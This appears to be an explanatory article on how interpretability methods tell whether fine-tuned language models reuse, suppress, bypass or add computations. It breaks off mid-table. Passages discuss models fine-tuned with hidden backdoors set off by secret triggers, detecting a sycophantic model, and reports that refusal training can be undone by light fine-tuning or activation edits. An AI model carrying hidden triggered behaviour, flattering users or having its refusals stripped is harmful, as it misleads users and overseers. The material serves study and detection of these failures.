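# Which computations a fine-tuned model reuses or bypasses, and how interpretability tries to find out

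## What would it mean for a fine-tuned model to reuse or bypass a computation?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned something general, usually on a much smaller set of examples, so that it does something new. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into a chat assistant, to make an assistant better at law, or to stop it from helping with malware. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with both versions can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see exactly how each weight changed. But these differences don't show which existing computations the new behaviour depends on, which still run but have less effect than before, and which remain intact but no longer start. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive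 at their outputs, have several methods for finding this out, and the methods share a few concepts.

### Inside a transformer

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the values that pass through it, differ with every input. Most current language models are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector, called the residual stream, as a channel that carries information between layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds a result back, and the stream itself does no processing. At any depth, it therefore equals the original token's vector plus everything that earlier layers wrote. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The paper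 reports hints that some components delete information by reading it and writing out its negative.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head carries information from one token position to another. One part of the head sets how much to draw from each earlier position, and another sets what to copy. Later positions can draw on earlier ones but never the reverse, and the answer comes from the last position. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt gives a text and then a question, information about the text can therefore reach the answer only through the positions after the text.

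The other kind of component is the neuron. Neurons sit in the feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, and each works on one token position at a time. A neuron compares the residual stream x with its own input vector k, passes the result through a simple non-linear function σ, and adds its output vector v to the stream, scaled by the number that comes out. For a whole layer this gives a sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

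The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for σ is relu, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed this reading, and researchers have since called k the key vector and v the value vector. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) applies the same reading to GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each.

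For any neuron in the sum, fine-tuning can change k, which determines what the neuron responds to, or v, which determines what it writes. It can also leave both alone and change earlier layers, so that the neuron receives a different x. Or it can change a later component so that it adds something in the direction opposite to what the neuron writes.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

A base model is usually a model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token. If a user asks it for the capital of Italy, it may reply with another quiz question because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, quiz questions in the training text mostly come in lists. In before-and-after comparisons, the term is used more loosely for the model before the fine-tuning under study, which may already be a chat assistant.

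Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. GRPO, an RL algorithm that *WildTrace* (2026) describes as widely used, samples a group of answers to each question and scores every answer relative to the rest of the group.

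Developers often apply several of these methods in sequence. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report running SFT, then DPO, then RL on their open reasoning model, with gains at each stage. They also released the weights from every stage, which outsiders need to compare the model across stages.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*, limits how the weights can change, and it can be combined with any of these training methods. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. For a d × k weight matrix W, it learns a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, where r is small, and the layer computes Wx + BAx. The weight update, ΔW = BA, depends on at most r directions in the input and changes the output along at most r directions. For a square matrix with 12,288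 rows, the width of GPT-3, setting r = 4 reduces the number of trainable parameters from 151 million to about 98,000.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to somebody, the small language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". The researchers isolated a set of components that produces this prediction. By their criteria, a circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model does, contain everything the model uses for the task, and contain nothing irrelevant.

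The first requirement is faithfulness. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes a test in which researchers leave the circuit unchanged but replace the activations outside it with those from a different prompt that calls for a different answer. If the model still predicts the original answer, "Mary", the circuit is faithful. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections, so the test disrupts nearly all of the network. In practice, researchers usually report faithfulness as the share of the full model's performance that remains when they disable everything outside the circuit.

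Ablating a component means disabling it by setting its output to zero or to its average over some dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend a more controlled operation in most situations. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Ablating the component would also remove any other information it carries, such as that the text is in English.

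The direction of patching determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a prompt where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not shows whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows whether the behaviour needs it. The results can differ when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. Breaking one then changes nothing, so an experimenter who tries only that will miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real models with backup attention heads that become active only after someone ablates the usual ones, and cite a case in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. They also warn that a patching result holds only for the prompts tested.

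The same operation works between two versions of one model, so it can be used to study fine-tuning. Laubrock copied internal states from a base model into its SFT version at chosen layers and token positions, to find where in the prompt the model's processing had changed. He also joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, a technique called model stitching, to find the layers where the change occurred.

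### Five outcomes and what would establish each

When fine-tuning changes what a model does, at least five things may have happened to the computations it had before, and one training run can produce several of them at once.

A fine-tuned model *reuses* a computation the base model already performed when its new behaviour depends causally on it. To show this, an experimenter has to identify the computation in the base model, ablate it in the fine-tuned model, and find that the new behaviour breaks while unrelated behaviour mostly survives. Finding the same components active in both models is not enough.

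Gupta and Gupta (2026) ran such a test in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They studied whether a model follows a passage in its prompt when the passage contradicts what it memorised. In a Qwen model with 336 attention heads, they removed the heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most, then repeated the search after SFT, DPO and GRPO training. Each fine-tuned model they searched shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model. The same search on a memory-recall task found none of those eight heads. Removing the eight heads cut the model's preference between the two competing answers by 6.76 units on the conflict task and by 0.35 on recall. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show whether the heads had this role straight after pretraining.

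In *amplification*, the fine-tuned model reuses a computation and gives it more effect. Strengthening that computation in the base model should then produce some of the new behaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model should remove the gain. Gupta and Gupta found a direction in the starting model's residual stream that separated cases where the model followed the passage from cases where it followed memory. Adding that direction to the starting model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain at a strength without serious side effects, which leaves most of the gain unexplained by this direction, at least at such strengths. Subtracting it from the DPO model lowered the rate of following the passage to 0.43, compared with 0.70 when they subtracted a random direction of equal size. Some of that drop is probably due to general damage to the model, because answers that matched neither source also became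 more common.

In *suppression*, the computation still runs, but fine-tuning weakens or cancels its effect on the output. Its activations should therefore be similar to those in the base model on the same inputs. The decisive test is to find what weakens or cancels the effect, whether a smaller output weight or a later component that writes the opposite, and show that undoing it restores the old behaviour.

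A fine-tuned model *bypasses* a computation when the computation is intact in the weights but the inputs that used to trigger it no longer do. A bypassed neuron stops firing on those inputs. Patching the base model's residual stream from just before that neuron into the fine-tuned model should make the neuron fire again and restore the old behaviour. Lee and colleagues described the effect of DPO on toxic text in GPT2-medium this way.

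A *new computation* is the hardest outcome to demonstrate because part of the claim is negative. Ablating the new components must destroy the behaviour, and transplanting them into the base model should produce it. But the experimenter must also show that no adjustment of what the base model already had would have produced the same behaviour, and failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. New and old computations can also coexist. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists several outcomes from earlier work, including a thin wrapper, which is a small addition that changes the output while leaving the underlying capabilities in place.

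No single intervention is strong evidence in any of these cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a pattern of results for strong evidence of a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find the circuit.

### One neuron, three ways to silence it

Fine-tuning can also remove a computation outright, so that the weights no longer contain it. A model with a single neuron shows how easily removal, bypass and suppression can be mistaken for one another. Suppose the model computes y = 3·relu(2x). At x = 1, the neuron's activation is 2 and the output is 6. Now suppose training must bring the output at x = 1 down to 0, and x = 1 is the only training input.

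Training can remove the neuron's contribution by changing its output weight from 3 to 0. It can bypass the neuron by having an earlier component lower the input by 1, so that the neuron receives 0 and does not activate. Or it can suppress the contribution by having a later component cancel it, subtracting 6 from the neuron's output. All three methods reach zero training error.

| Version | Output at x = 0.5 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 | Neuron's activation at x = 1 | Neuron's contribution at x = 1 |
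|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bypass | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation | −3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Identical behaviour on the training input therefore does not show which mechanism the model uses. More behavioural tests help only if they include inputs on which the mechanisms give different outputs. The output at x = 2 exposes removal, but bypass and cancellation both give 6x − 6 for every x from 1 upwards, so no number of tests in that range can tell them apart. Their outputs differ as soon as x falls below 1. It is easy to think of testing there when the input is a single variable, but a language model's inputs are whole texts, and nobody can test them all.

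Looking inside the model is quicker, because the last two columns distinguish the three versions at x = 1, without any new input. Interventions then confirm which version it is. Patching the original, unshifted input into the neuron restores the output to 6 under bypass and has no effect in the other two versions. Deleting the later subtraction restores it to 6 under cancellation. Neither intervention restores 6 in the removed version, although the neuron there still detects its input, and training would have to relearn only one number.

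### Why the mechanism matters

The most general reason to care whether a fine-tuned model reuses or bypasses a computation is to predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot fully capture a model's behaviour, since some of it may appear only in unforeseen circumstances. In a small example from *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers pretrained models on two copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one. When pretraining had balanced the tasks, patching a single component was enough to recover either of them, so both used shared components. With imbalanced pretraining, the tasks relied more on separate components. The more the tasks shared, the more the models also refused the task they were still supposed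 to perform.

A model that fails at an old task after fine-tuning may have lost the relevant weights, in which case only retraining will help, or it may still have them but no longer use them. Laubrock asked six language models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Fine-tuning made the answers worse on average, yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still separate the two kinds of text well. This suggests that the models kept the relevant weights but stopped using them. It doesn't prove it, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses.

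This matters most when the goal is to remove an ability, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Sharkey and colleagues interpret the work available in early 2025 as a sign that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits to existing circuitry, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo. They point to cases where others had already reversed models' refusals, either with a little more fine-tuning or by intervening on activations while the model ran. A test that only counts refusals cannot distinguish a model that has lost the ability from one that has kept it.

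## What can be read from the difference between the old weights and the new?

In the one-neuron model above, subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows which mechanism is at work, because removal, bypass and cancellation each change a different component. In a large language model, fine-tuning can change billions of weights by small amounts in every layer, so an analyst has to summarise ΔW. The usual summaries are its overall size, the angle through which each neuron's weight vector has rotated, the number of weights that changed, and the directions in which the update acts most strongly. More recently, researchers have trained or prompted language models to interpret weights.

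### Size and angle

Analysts usually measure the size of a weight matrix W by its Frobenius norm, ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the norm of the change, ‖ΔW‖, by ‖W‖ gives the relative change, which can be compared across layers of different sizes. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) compared two RL runs, one using full fine-tuning on a model with 14 billion parameters and the other using LoRA on a model with 32 billion. The relative change was about seven times as large under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also changed the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, which the LoRA run left unchanged because it had no adapters on them.

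After full fine-tuning on mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.458 to 0.222 in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. A LoRA version of similar size scored 0.467. Verma attributes the drop to the changed token matrices. The comparison can't establish that, because full fine-tuning also ran for twice as many steps (200 against 100), and Verma's measurements suggest that it moves the other weights much further too. Copying the base model's token matrices back into the fine-tuned model would test the explanation more directly.

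The size of ΔW is more useful for deciding where to look. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a challenge in which participants searched fine-tuned models for hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. For the warm-up model, comparing the size of ΔW across components was enough to show which ones the fine-tuning had altered, but it did not reveal the trigger.

Norms don't measure direction, so analysts also compute the cosine similarity between a neuron's old and new weight vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are at right angles. Going from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles the neuron's gain and leaves the cosine at 1, while going from (3, 4) to (4, 3) keeps the length and lowers the cosine to 0.96. Small changes barely lower the cosine. A change at right angles to the original vector, with relative size ε, gives a cosine of 1/√(1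 + ε²), so a vector can change by 14% of its length and still have a cosine of 0.99. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the weights of GPT2-medium had cosines above 0.99 with their original values after DPO, although the model produced much less toxic text. A high cosine does show that a neuron still responds to nearly the same input pattern, but whether it still receives that pattern depends on the layers before it.

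### How many weights moved

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that RL changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Verma found no such subnetwork, because no weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights in its matrix, the threshold Verma used for counting a weight as changed.

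The two findings are compatible, because the count depends on the cut-off. Suppose that an update is completely diffuse: every weight moves by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.1% of that of the base weights. The same update then gives these counts:

| Cut-off, as a share of the base weights' standard deviation | Weights that count as changed |
|---|---|
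| 1% | practically none |
| 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 32% |
| 0.05% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 92% |

Any cut-off between about 0.10% and 0.20% would produce "a subnetwork of 5% to 30%", though by construction no part of this update is special.

Verma's zero is also less informative than it looks. In the full fine-tuning run, the relative change in the attention and feed-forward layers was at most about a thousandth, so the cut-off was roughly nine times the typical (root-mean-square) change. In any set of numbers, at most 1/k² of them can exceed k times the root-mean-square value, so little more than 1% of these weights could have exceeded the cut-off. The measurement rules out a small group of weights that each changed a lot, but not a group that changed slightly while the rest stayed the same.

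Rounding also erases small changes. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. A stored weight of about 0.02 stays the same unless training moves it by more than about 0.00006. Training can therefore change every weight and still leave most of the saved weights identical to the originals.

Finding out whether a subnetwork matters takes an intervention, because the number of weights it contains doesn't show this. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the weights that had changed and obtained nearly the same model as before. This shows that those weights are sufficient, but others might have worked as well. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, cite later work suggesting that random sparse subnetworks may be enough for RL.

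In other settings, it matters a great deal which weights are trained. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model that rarely finished its reasoning, using the model's own correct answers to mathematics problems. Training only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients raised accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised it only to 16.3%. A weight can also move without mattering, for instance if it is an interference weight, a by-product of packing many features into few neurons. Verma proposes ranking the weights by how far they moved and ablating the top 5%, 10% or 30%, since a fixed cut-off of 1% selects none.

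Tiny changes in the weights can produce output changes concentrated on a few tokens. Verma had the base model continue 32 mathematics prompts, then scored the resulting 2,048 tokens under both the base model and the RL model. Half of the total change in log-probability fell on 5% of the tokens, and the change was largest where the base model had been least certain (a rank correlation of 0.95). Verma concludes that RL edits the points where the model chooses between paths. But some of this pattern would appear under any update. If an update adds 0.1 to the score of one of two options, an option at 50% rises to 52.5%, while one at 99% rises to 99.1%. The same update changes the log-probability about 50 times as much in the first case.

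### The directions in which an update acts

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and writes along one output direction. Take a weight update with rows (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6). The input (0.6, 0.8) gives

3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0,

so the output is (5, 0). The input (0.8, −0.6), which has the same length and is at right angles to the first, gives (0, 1). The update therefore consists of two pieces. One responds to (0.6, 0.8) and writes along the first output axis with strength 5, while the other responds to (0.8, −0.6) and writes along the second axis with strength 1. The strengths are the singular values, and the input and output directions are the singular vectors. Deleting the weaker piece leaves a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), which keeps 25/26, or 96%, of the squared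 size.

When one singular value of a weight update is far larger than the rest, the update changes the layer's output mostly along one direction. The SVD of the warm-up model's update in the Jane Street challenge showed this pattern, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* interprets it as a very targeted change, probably made with LoRA on the feed-forward layers.

#### Does ΔW strengthen what W already contains?

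Hu and colleagues used SVD in their original LoRA paper to compare an update with the matrix it modifies. They examined a query matrix in the 48th layer of GPT-3. Query matrices help determine which tokens an attention head attends to. They took the four input directions and four output directions of a rank-4 LoRA update and measured how strongly the pretrained matrix W already connected these inputs to these outputs. This strength is ‖UᵀWV‖, where the columns of U are the output directions and the columns of V are the input directions.

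W scored 0.32 between the four pairs of directions that fine-tuning changed most, 21.67 between its own four strongest pairs, and 0.02 between random directions. The random score is what one would expect by chance, since the norm of W was 61.95 and 61.95 × 4/12,288 is 0.02. So W already had a connection between the directions that fine-tuning changed most, about 16 times stronger than chance but very weak compared with W's main ones. The update had a norm of 6.91. Dividing this by 0.32 gives 21.6, which the paper reports as an amplification factor of 21.5. Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA may amplify features that pretraining had learned but not emphasised.

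This is the earliest evidence from ΔW for something like reuse, but it is weaker than the word "amplify" suggests. The factor depends on the rank the experimenter picks. With a rank of 64, the norms were 3.57 and 1.90, which gives a factor of 1.9. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that only a few directions need strengthening. A norm also discards signs. If W connects two directions with strength 1 and the update adds −20, the formula still gives an amplification factor of 20, although the update has reversed the connection. The analysis also never runs the model, so it can't show how often real inputs point in these directions or whether the task depends on them.

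#### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They applied SVD to the whole fine-tuned matrix, W + ΔW, and compared each of its strongest singular vectors with all the singular vectors of W. After LoRA, some of these strongest vectors had a low cosine similarity to every singular vector of W. They called these vectors intruder dimensions, and full fine-tuning did not produce them in the same way.

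The same update can both amplify an existing direction and create an intruder, depending on the measure. Let W be a 100 × 100 matrix with slightly different entries between 0.9 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular vectors are the 100 coordinate axes. Let u be the vector whose entries are all 0.1, so that it has length 1 and its cosine with each axis is 0.1. W multiplies u by about 1. Now add an update that multiplies u by 20. By Hu and colleagues' measure, this amplifies an existing direction by a factor of 20. By Shuttleworth and colleagues' measure, it creates an intruder, because the strongest singular vector of the new matrix is almost exactly u, which resembles none of the old ones. A direction can therefore be both "already present in W" and "new", and neither label is enough to tell whether the model reuses a computation.

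Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested the effect of the intruder dimensions by reducing their singular values after training. The model became better at predicting pretraining text and performed almost as well on the new task. The intruder dimensions were therefore a cause of forgetting, and the new skill depended on them much less than their large singular values would suggest.

#### Splitting an update into a head and a tail

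Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition in an experiment on preference tuning. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 and split each update into a "head", the 16 strongest pieces, and a "tail", the rest. Because the head and tail add up exactly to the original update, the team could load either one by itself into the base model.

They first tracked how concentrated the updates became during training, using the effective rank. This is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each taken as a share of their total. It equals 64 for 64 equal singular values and 1.57 for the example above, with values of 5 and 1. In a small Qwen model, the median effective rank fell only about 5% early in training, from 43.6 to 41.5, and ended at 42.0. Across 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data, the gap between a few leading singular values and the rest also widened. Zhang and colleagues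 describe this as a compact head with a persistent tail. Measured by effective rank, though, the updates stayed spread over many directions.

The interventions are more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained one adapter mostly on short, direct tasks and another mostly on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Loading only an adapter's head produced most of the change in behaviour, while loading only its tail left the model behaving much like the base model. They then combined the head of each adapter with the tail of the other, and the mixtures behaved most like the adapter that supplied the head.

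But the head is by definition the larger part of the update, so some of its dominance may reflect size. Scaling the tail up to the head's norm would help to test this. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues cut the update down to its head after every training step, and the model did much worse than with normal training, especially on tasks unlike the training examples. Yet in the finished reasoning adapter, the head alone did better on such tasks than the full update. The tail may therefore be useful during training but still harm some behaviour in the finished model.

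All of this work examines which part of an update causes a behaviour but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, does not locate the attention heads, neurons or pathways that carry it out.

### Why the rows of A and the columns of B have no fixed meaning

A LoRA update comes as two thin matrices, and it is tempting to interpret them piece by piece: this row of A detects legal language, and the matching column of B writes a formal tone. The factors don't support such a reading. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

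BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA),

because M⁻¹ and M cancel. BM⁻¹ and MA are a different pair of matrices, but the fine-tuned model computes exactly the same function with them.

One way to write the update from the earlier example is as the product BA, where B has rows (5, 0) and (0, 1) and A has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Choosing M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) changes the first row of A to (1.4, 0.2) and the rows of B to (5, −5) and (0, 1). The product still has rows (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6). An analyst interpreting the first row of A would therefore study (0.6, 0.8) in one case and (1.4, 0.2) in the other, even though the update is the same. The pair that training reaches depends on details such as the random starting values.

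All equivalent pairs have the same product ΔW, and the update can respond to the same input directions and write the same output directions. At rank 1, M is a single number, so only the scale and sign of the two vectors are ambiguous. For higher ranks, Zhang and colleagues apply SVD to the product BA rather than to A and B separately. If the singular values are all different, the result is unique apart from signs. This makes results comparable between adapters, but it doesn't make each piece meaningful, because SVD forces its directions to be at right angles and a model's features need not be. TopKLoRA reduces the ambiguity differently, by putting a non-linear step between A and B so that most choices of M change the function.

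The ambiguity also affects neural networks that take weights as their input. Researchers have trained such networks for years, mostly to recover another network's training settings or predict its test performance (Atkinson, 2024, *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*). A network trained on raw A and B matrices may learn arbitrary features of the factorisation. *W2T* (2026) avoids this by first using SVD to convert every LoRA update to a standard form, so that equivalent pairs look identical. A transformer then takes the result as input and predicts properties of the adapter, such as its purpose and performance. These properties describe behaviour, so a correct prediction that an adapter handles legal text would not show whether the fine-tuned model does so by reusing an old computation.

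### Training a model to describe its own update

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method for getting plain-language answers about a weight difference, ΔW. The method applies ΔW to the model, adds a second LoRA adapter, and asks the combined model a question about itself.

Training this second adapter requires many updates with known descriptions, so Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each was trained to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. Another language model rated the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. The average for Qwen3-4B was 4.76. Without the adapter, the fine-tuned models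 scored 1.21 on the same question, and guessing the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

The adapter was trained only on rank-1 updates, but it also worked on LoRA updates of higher rank. On full fine-tuning, it did well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B. It also handled a kind of trigger that was not in its training data, an invisible character in the user's message, with scores of 4.58 and 4.66. In a second test, an adapter summarised the news story a model had been fine-tuned on and scored 4.22.

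The method can therefore reveal behaviour that ordinary questioning misses, but it works only in narrow cases. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than no adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the three-digit trigger code, but the adapters got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models, no better than guessing.

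The second failure matters more for the question of reuse and bypass, because the trigger determines when the behaviour runs. Goel and colleagues hypothesize that the model may only need to start the hidden behaviour and report what comes out to name the topic, but would have to work backwards through whatever detects the trigger to name the trigger itself. They compare this to a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy. Anyone who reads the program can see what it will print, but not which password it accepts. How Diff Interpretation Tuning arrives at its descriptions of what an update makes a model do is also unexplained, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds to the changed weights or to the activations that those weights produce.

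### Weight-space programming

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, tested general language models that had not been trained for the purpose. Most of their experiments concern whole networks, not updates. In the simplest, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra all 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as plain numbers and asked which game the network played. GPT-6 Astra had no tools, and it answered correctly for all four networks they tried. In the best-known experiment, they asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Syed also studied, better at mathematics without training that model. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented both results as examples of one ability, to read and write neural network weights "natively".

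In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects that reading raw weights and analyzing them with programs are different techniques. GPT-6 Astra read raw weights without tools in only three of the experiments, on networks with between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. It used Python programs in every experiment on a language model, and in the Qwen experiment it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Success with a tiny network is therefore little evidence that a language model can understand another language model by looking at its weights.

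Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that the game test was easy because the network's inputs correspond to squares on a grid and carry labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of Python can map which squares the first layer responds to most. If the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, the game is probably Breakout, because the player's paddle moves there. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, which correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after 46 to 65 minutes on each. This fits Goedecke's view that the answer can be found without deep analysis. The test identifies the network's behaviour from a first layer that happens to be laid out like the screen.

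In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra did recover a piece of mechanism by finding the copying heads in three small transformers. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what followed it. GPT-6 Astra used a formula that Elhage and colleagues had published for finding them. The researchers checked its answers against measurements on the running models and found that it had identified every copying head, with no false alarms. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers this experiment the strongest part of the work on reading weights in language models. It shows that weights alone can reveal a mechanism when someone already knows what to look for in them.

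No such formula exists for most behaviours. In the test that comes closest to reading a fine-tuning update, GPT-6 Astra had to identify which of two versions of a Gemma model had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. It failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right three times out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

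### What the Qwen edit actually did

The ΔW from the Qwen experiment is unusually well studied because several people analyzed the edit within weeks. The original model tended to repeat itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers hit that limit before the edit and 33% did after. On a small Gemma model that rarely loops, the same approach raised accuracy only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. According to Maier, the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability.

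Goedecke points out that the method was familiar. GPT-6 Astra wrote pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed the difference in the model's activations, and weakened the weights that contributed most to it. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) worked out that the resulting edit is a form of activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while a model runs. If m is the list of neuron activations in a layer and d is the direction associated with looping, the edit has the form ΔW = −dcᵀ, where c sets how much each neuron counts. The layer's output then changes by −(c · m)d, which is always along the same line but varies in size with which neurons are active. The SVD of this update has only one nonzero component.

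This mechanistic description was possible because d came from an experiment on activations. Someone who had only the finished ΔW could have extracted d by SVD, but could not have known that d was related to repetition.

The fix did not require those particular weights. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, chose the weights with a standard optimisation method and got the same effect with an eighth as many changes. Barry also found that a plain steering vector produces it too. Syed's gradient-based edits changed other weights, in the first three layers, and beat the GPT-6 Astra edit at every token limit up to 16,000. At the full limit the GPT-6 Astra edit did better, with 52.1% in Syed's reproduction against about 45.7%. Combining it with one of Syed's edits at half strength gave 62.2%, and the answers used half as many tokens, so the two edits don't simply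 duplicate each other, even though both stop the same visible fault.

Syed's edits also show why ΔW has to be interpreted together with the activations. In each of the first three layers, the gradients concentrated the edits on the channel (coordinate) whose value varied least from token to token. If an input channel always carries a value of about a, changing its column of weights by δ adds about aδ to the output, whatever the text. Such an edit works like adding a constant vector, and when Syed added three fixed vectors to the unedited model, its accuracy matched that of the weight edit. On a channel that varied with the text, the same δ would have made the output depend on the input in a new way. ΔW would be identical, so telling the two cases apart requires running the model on real text.

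## Can learned gates show which neurons a new task uses?

Researchers can restrict fine-tuning so that each learned parameter belongs to a single neuron, instead of interpreting ΔW afterward. The base weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only gates, factors that set whether, or how much, each neuron's output contributes to the computation. If a few hundred gates are enough for a new task, they look like a list of the neurons the task uses. Ghasemlou (2026) proposed TauGate in *Dopamine* with this interpretation in mind.

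### How TauGate works

Ghasemlou argues that weight updates such as LoRA's don't directly show which internal computations a new task reuses or bypasses. The alternative is to treat adaptation as a change of mode, in which the model selects and rescales computations it already has while its weights stay fixed. The idea comes from neuroscience. Chemicals such as dopamine can change how readily neurons in the brain fire and how strongly they contribute, without rewiring them. Ghasemlou uses this as an analogy and doesn't claim biological realism.

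In a layer with frozen weights, each neuron computes a number z, its weighted input plus its bias, and then its activation relu(z). TauGate gives each neuron a trainable threshold τ and a trainable gain γ, and changes the activation to

γ · relu(z) · g, where g = sigmoid(s(z − τ)).

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0. The gate g is therefore close to 0 when z is far below the threshold and close to 1 when z is far above it. The constant s sets how sharp the transition is.

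After training, a user can replace the smooth gate with a hard one, which is 1 if z is greater than τ and 0 otherwise. Each input then has a definite set of active neurons to inspect, and skipping the inactive ones could save computation. To encourage small sets, the training objective can include a penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the layers' average gate values. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons active but reduces accuracy somewhat.

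For a neuron with a threshold of 1, a gain of 1 and s = 5, the activations are:

| z | Plain ReLU | Smooth gate | Hard gate | Plain ReLU with the bias lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
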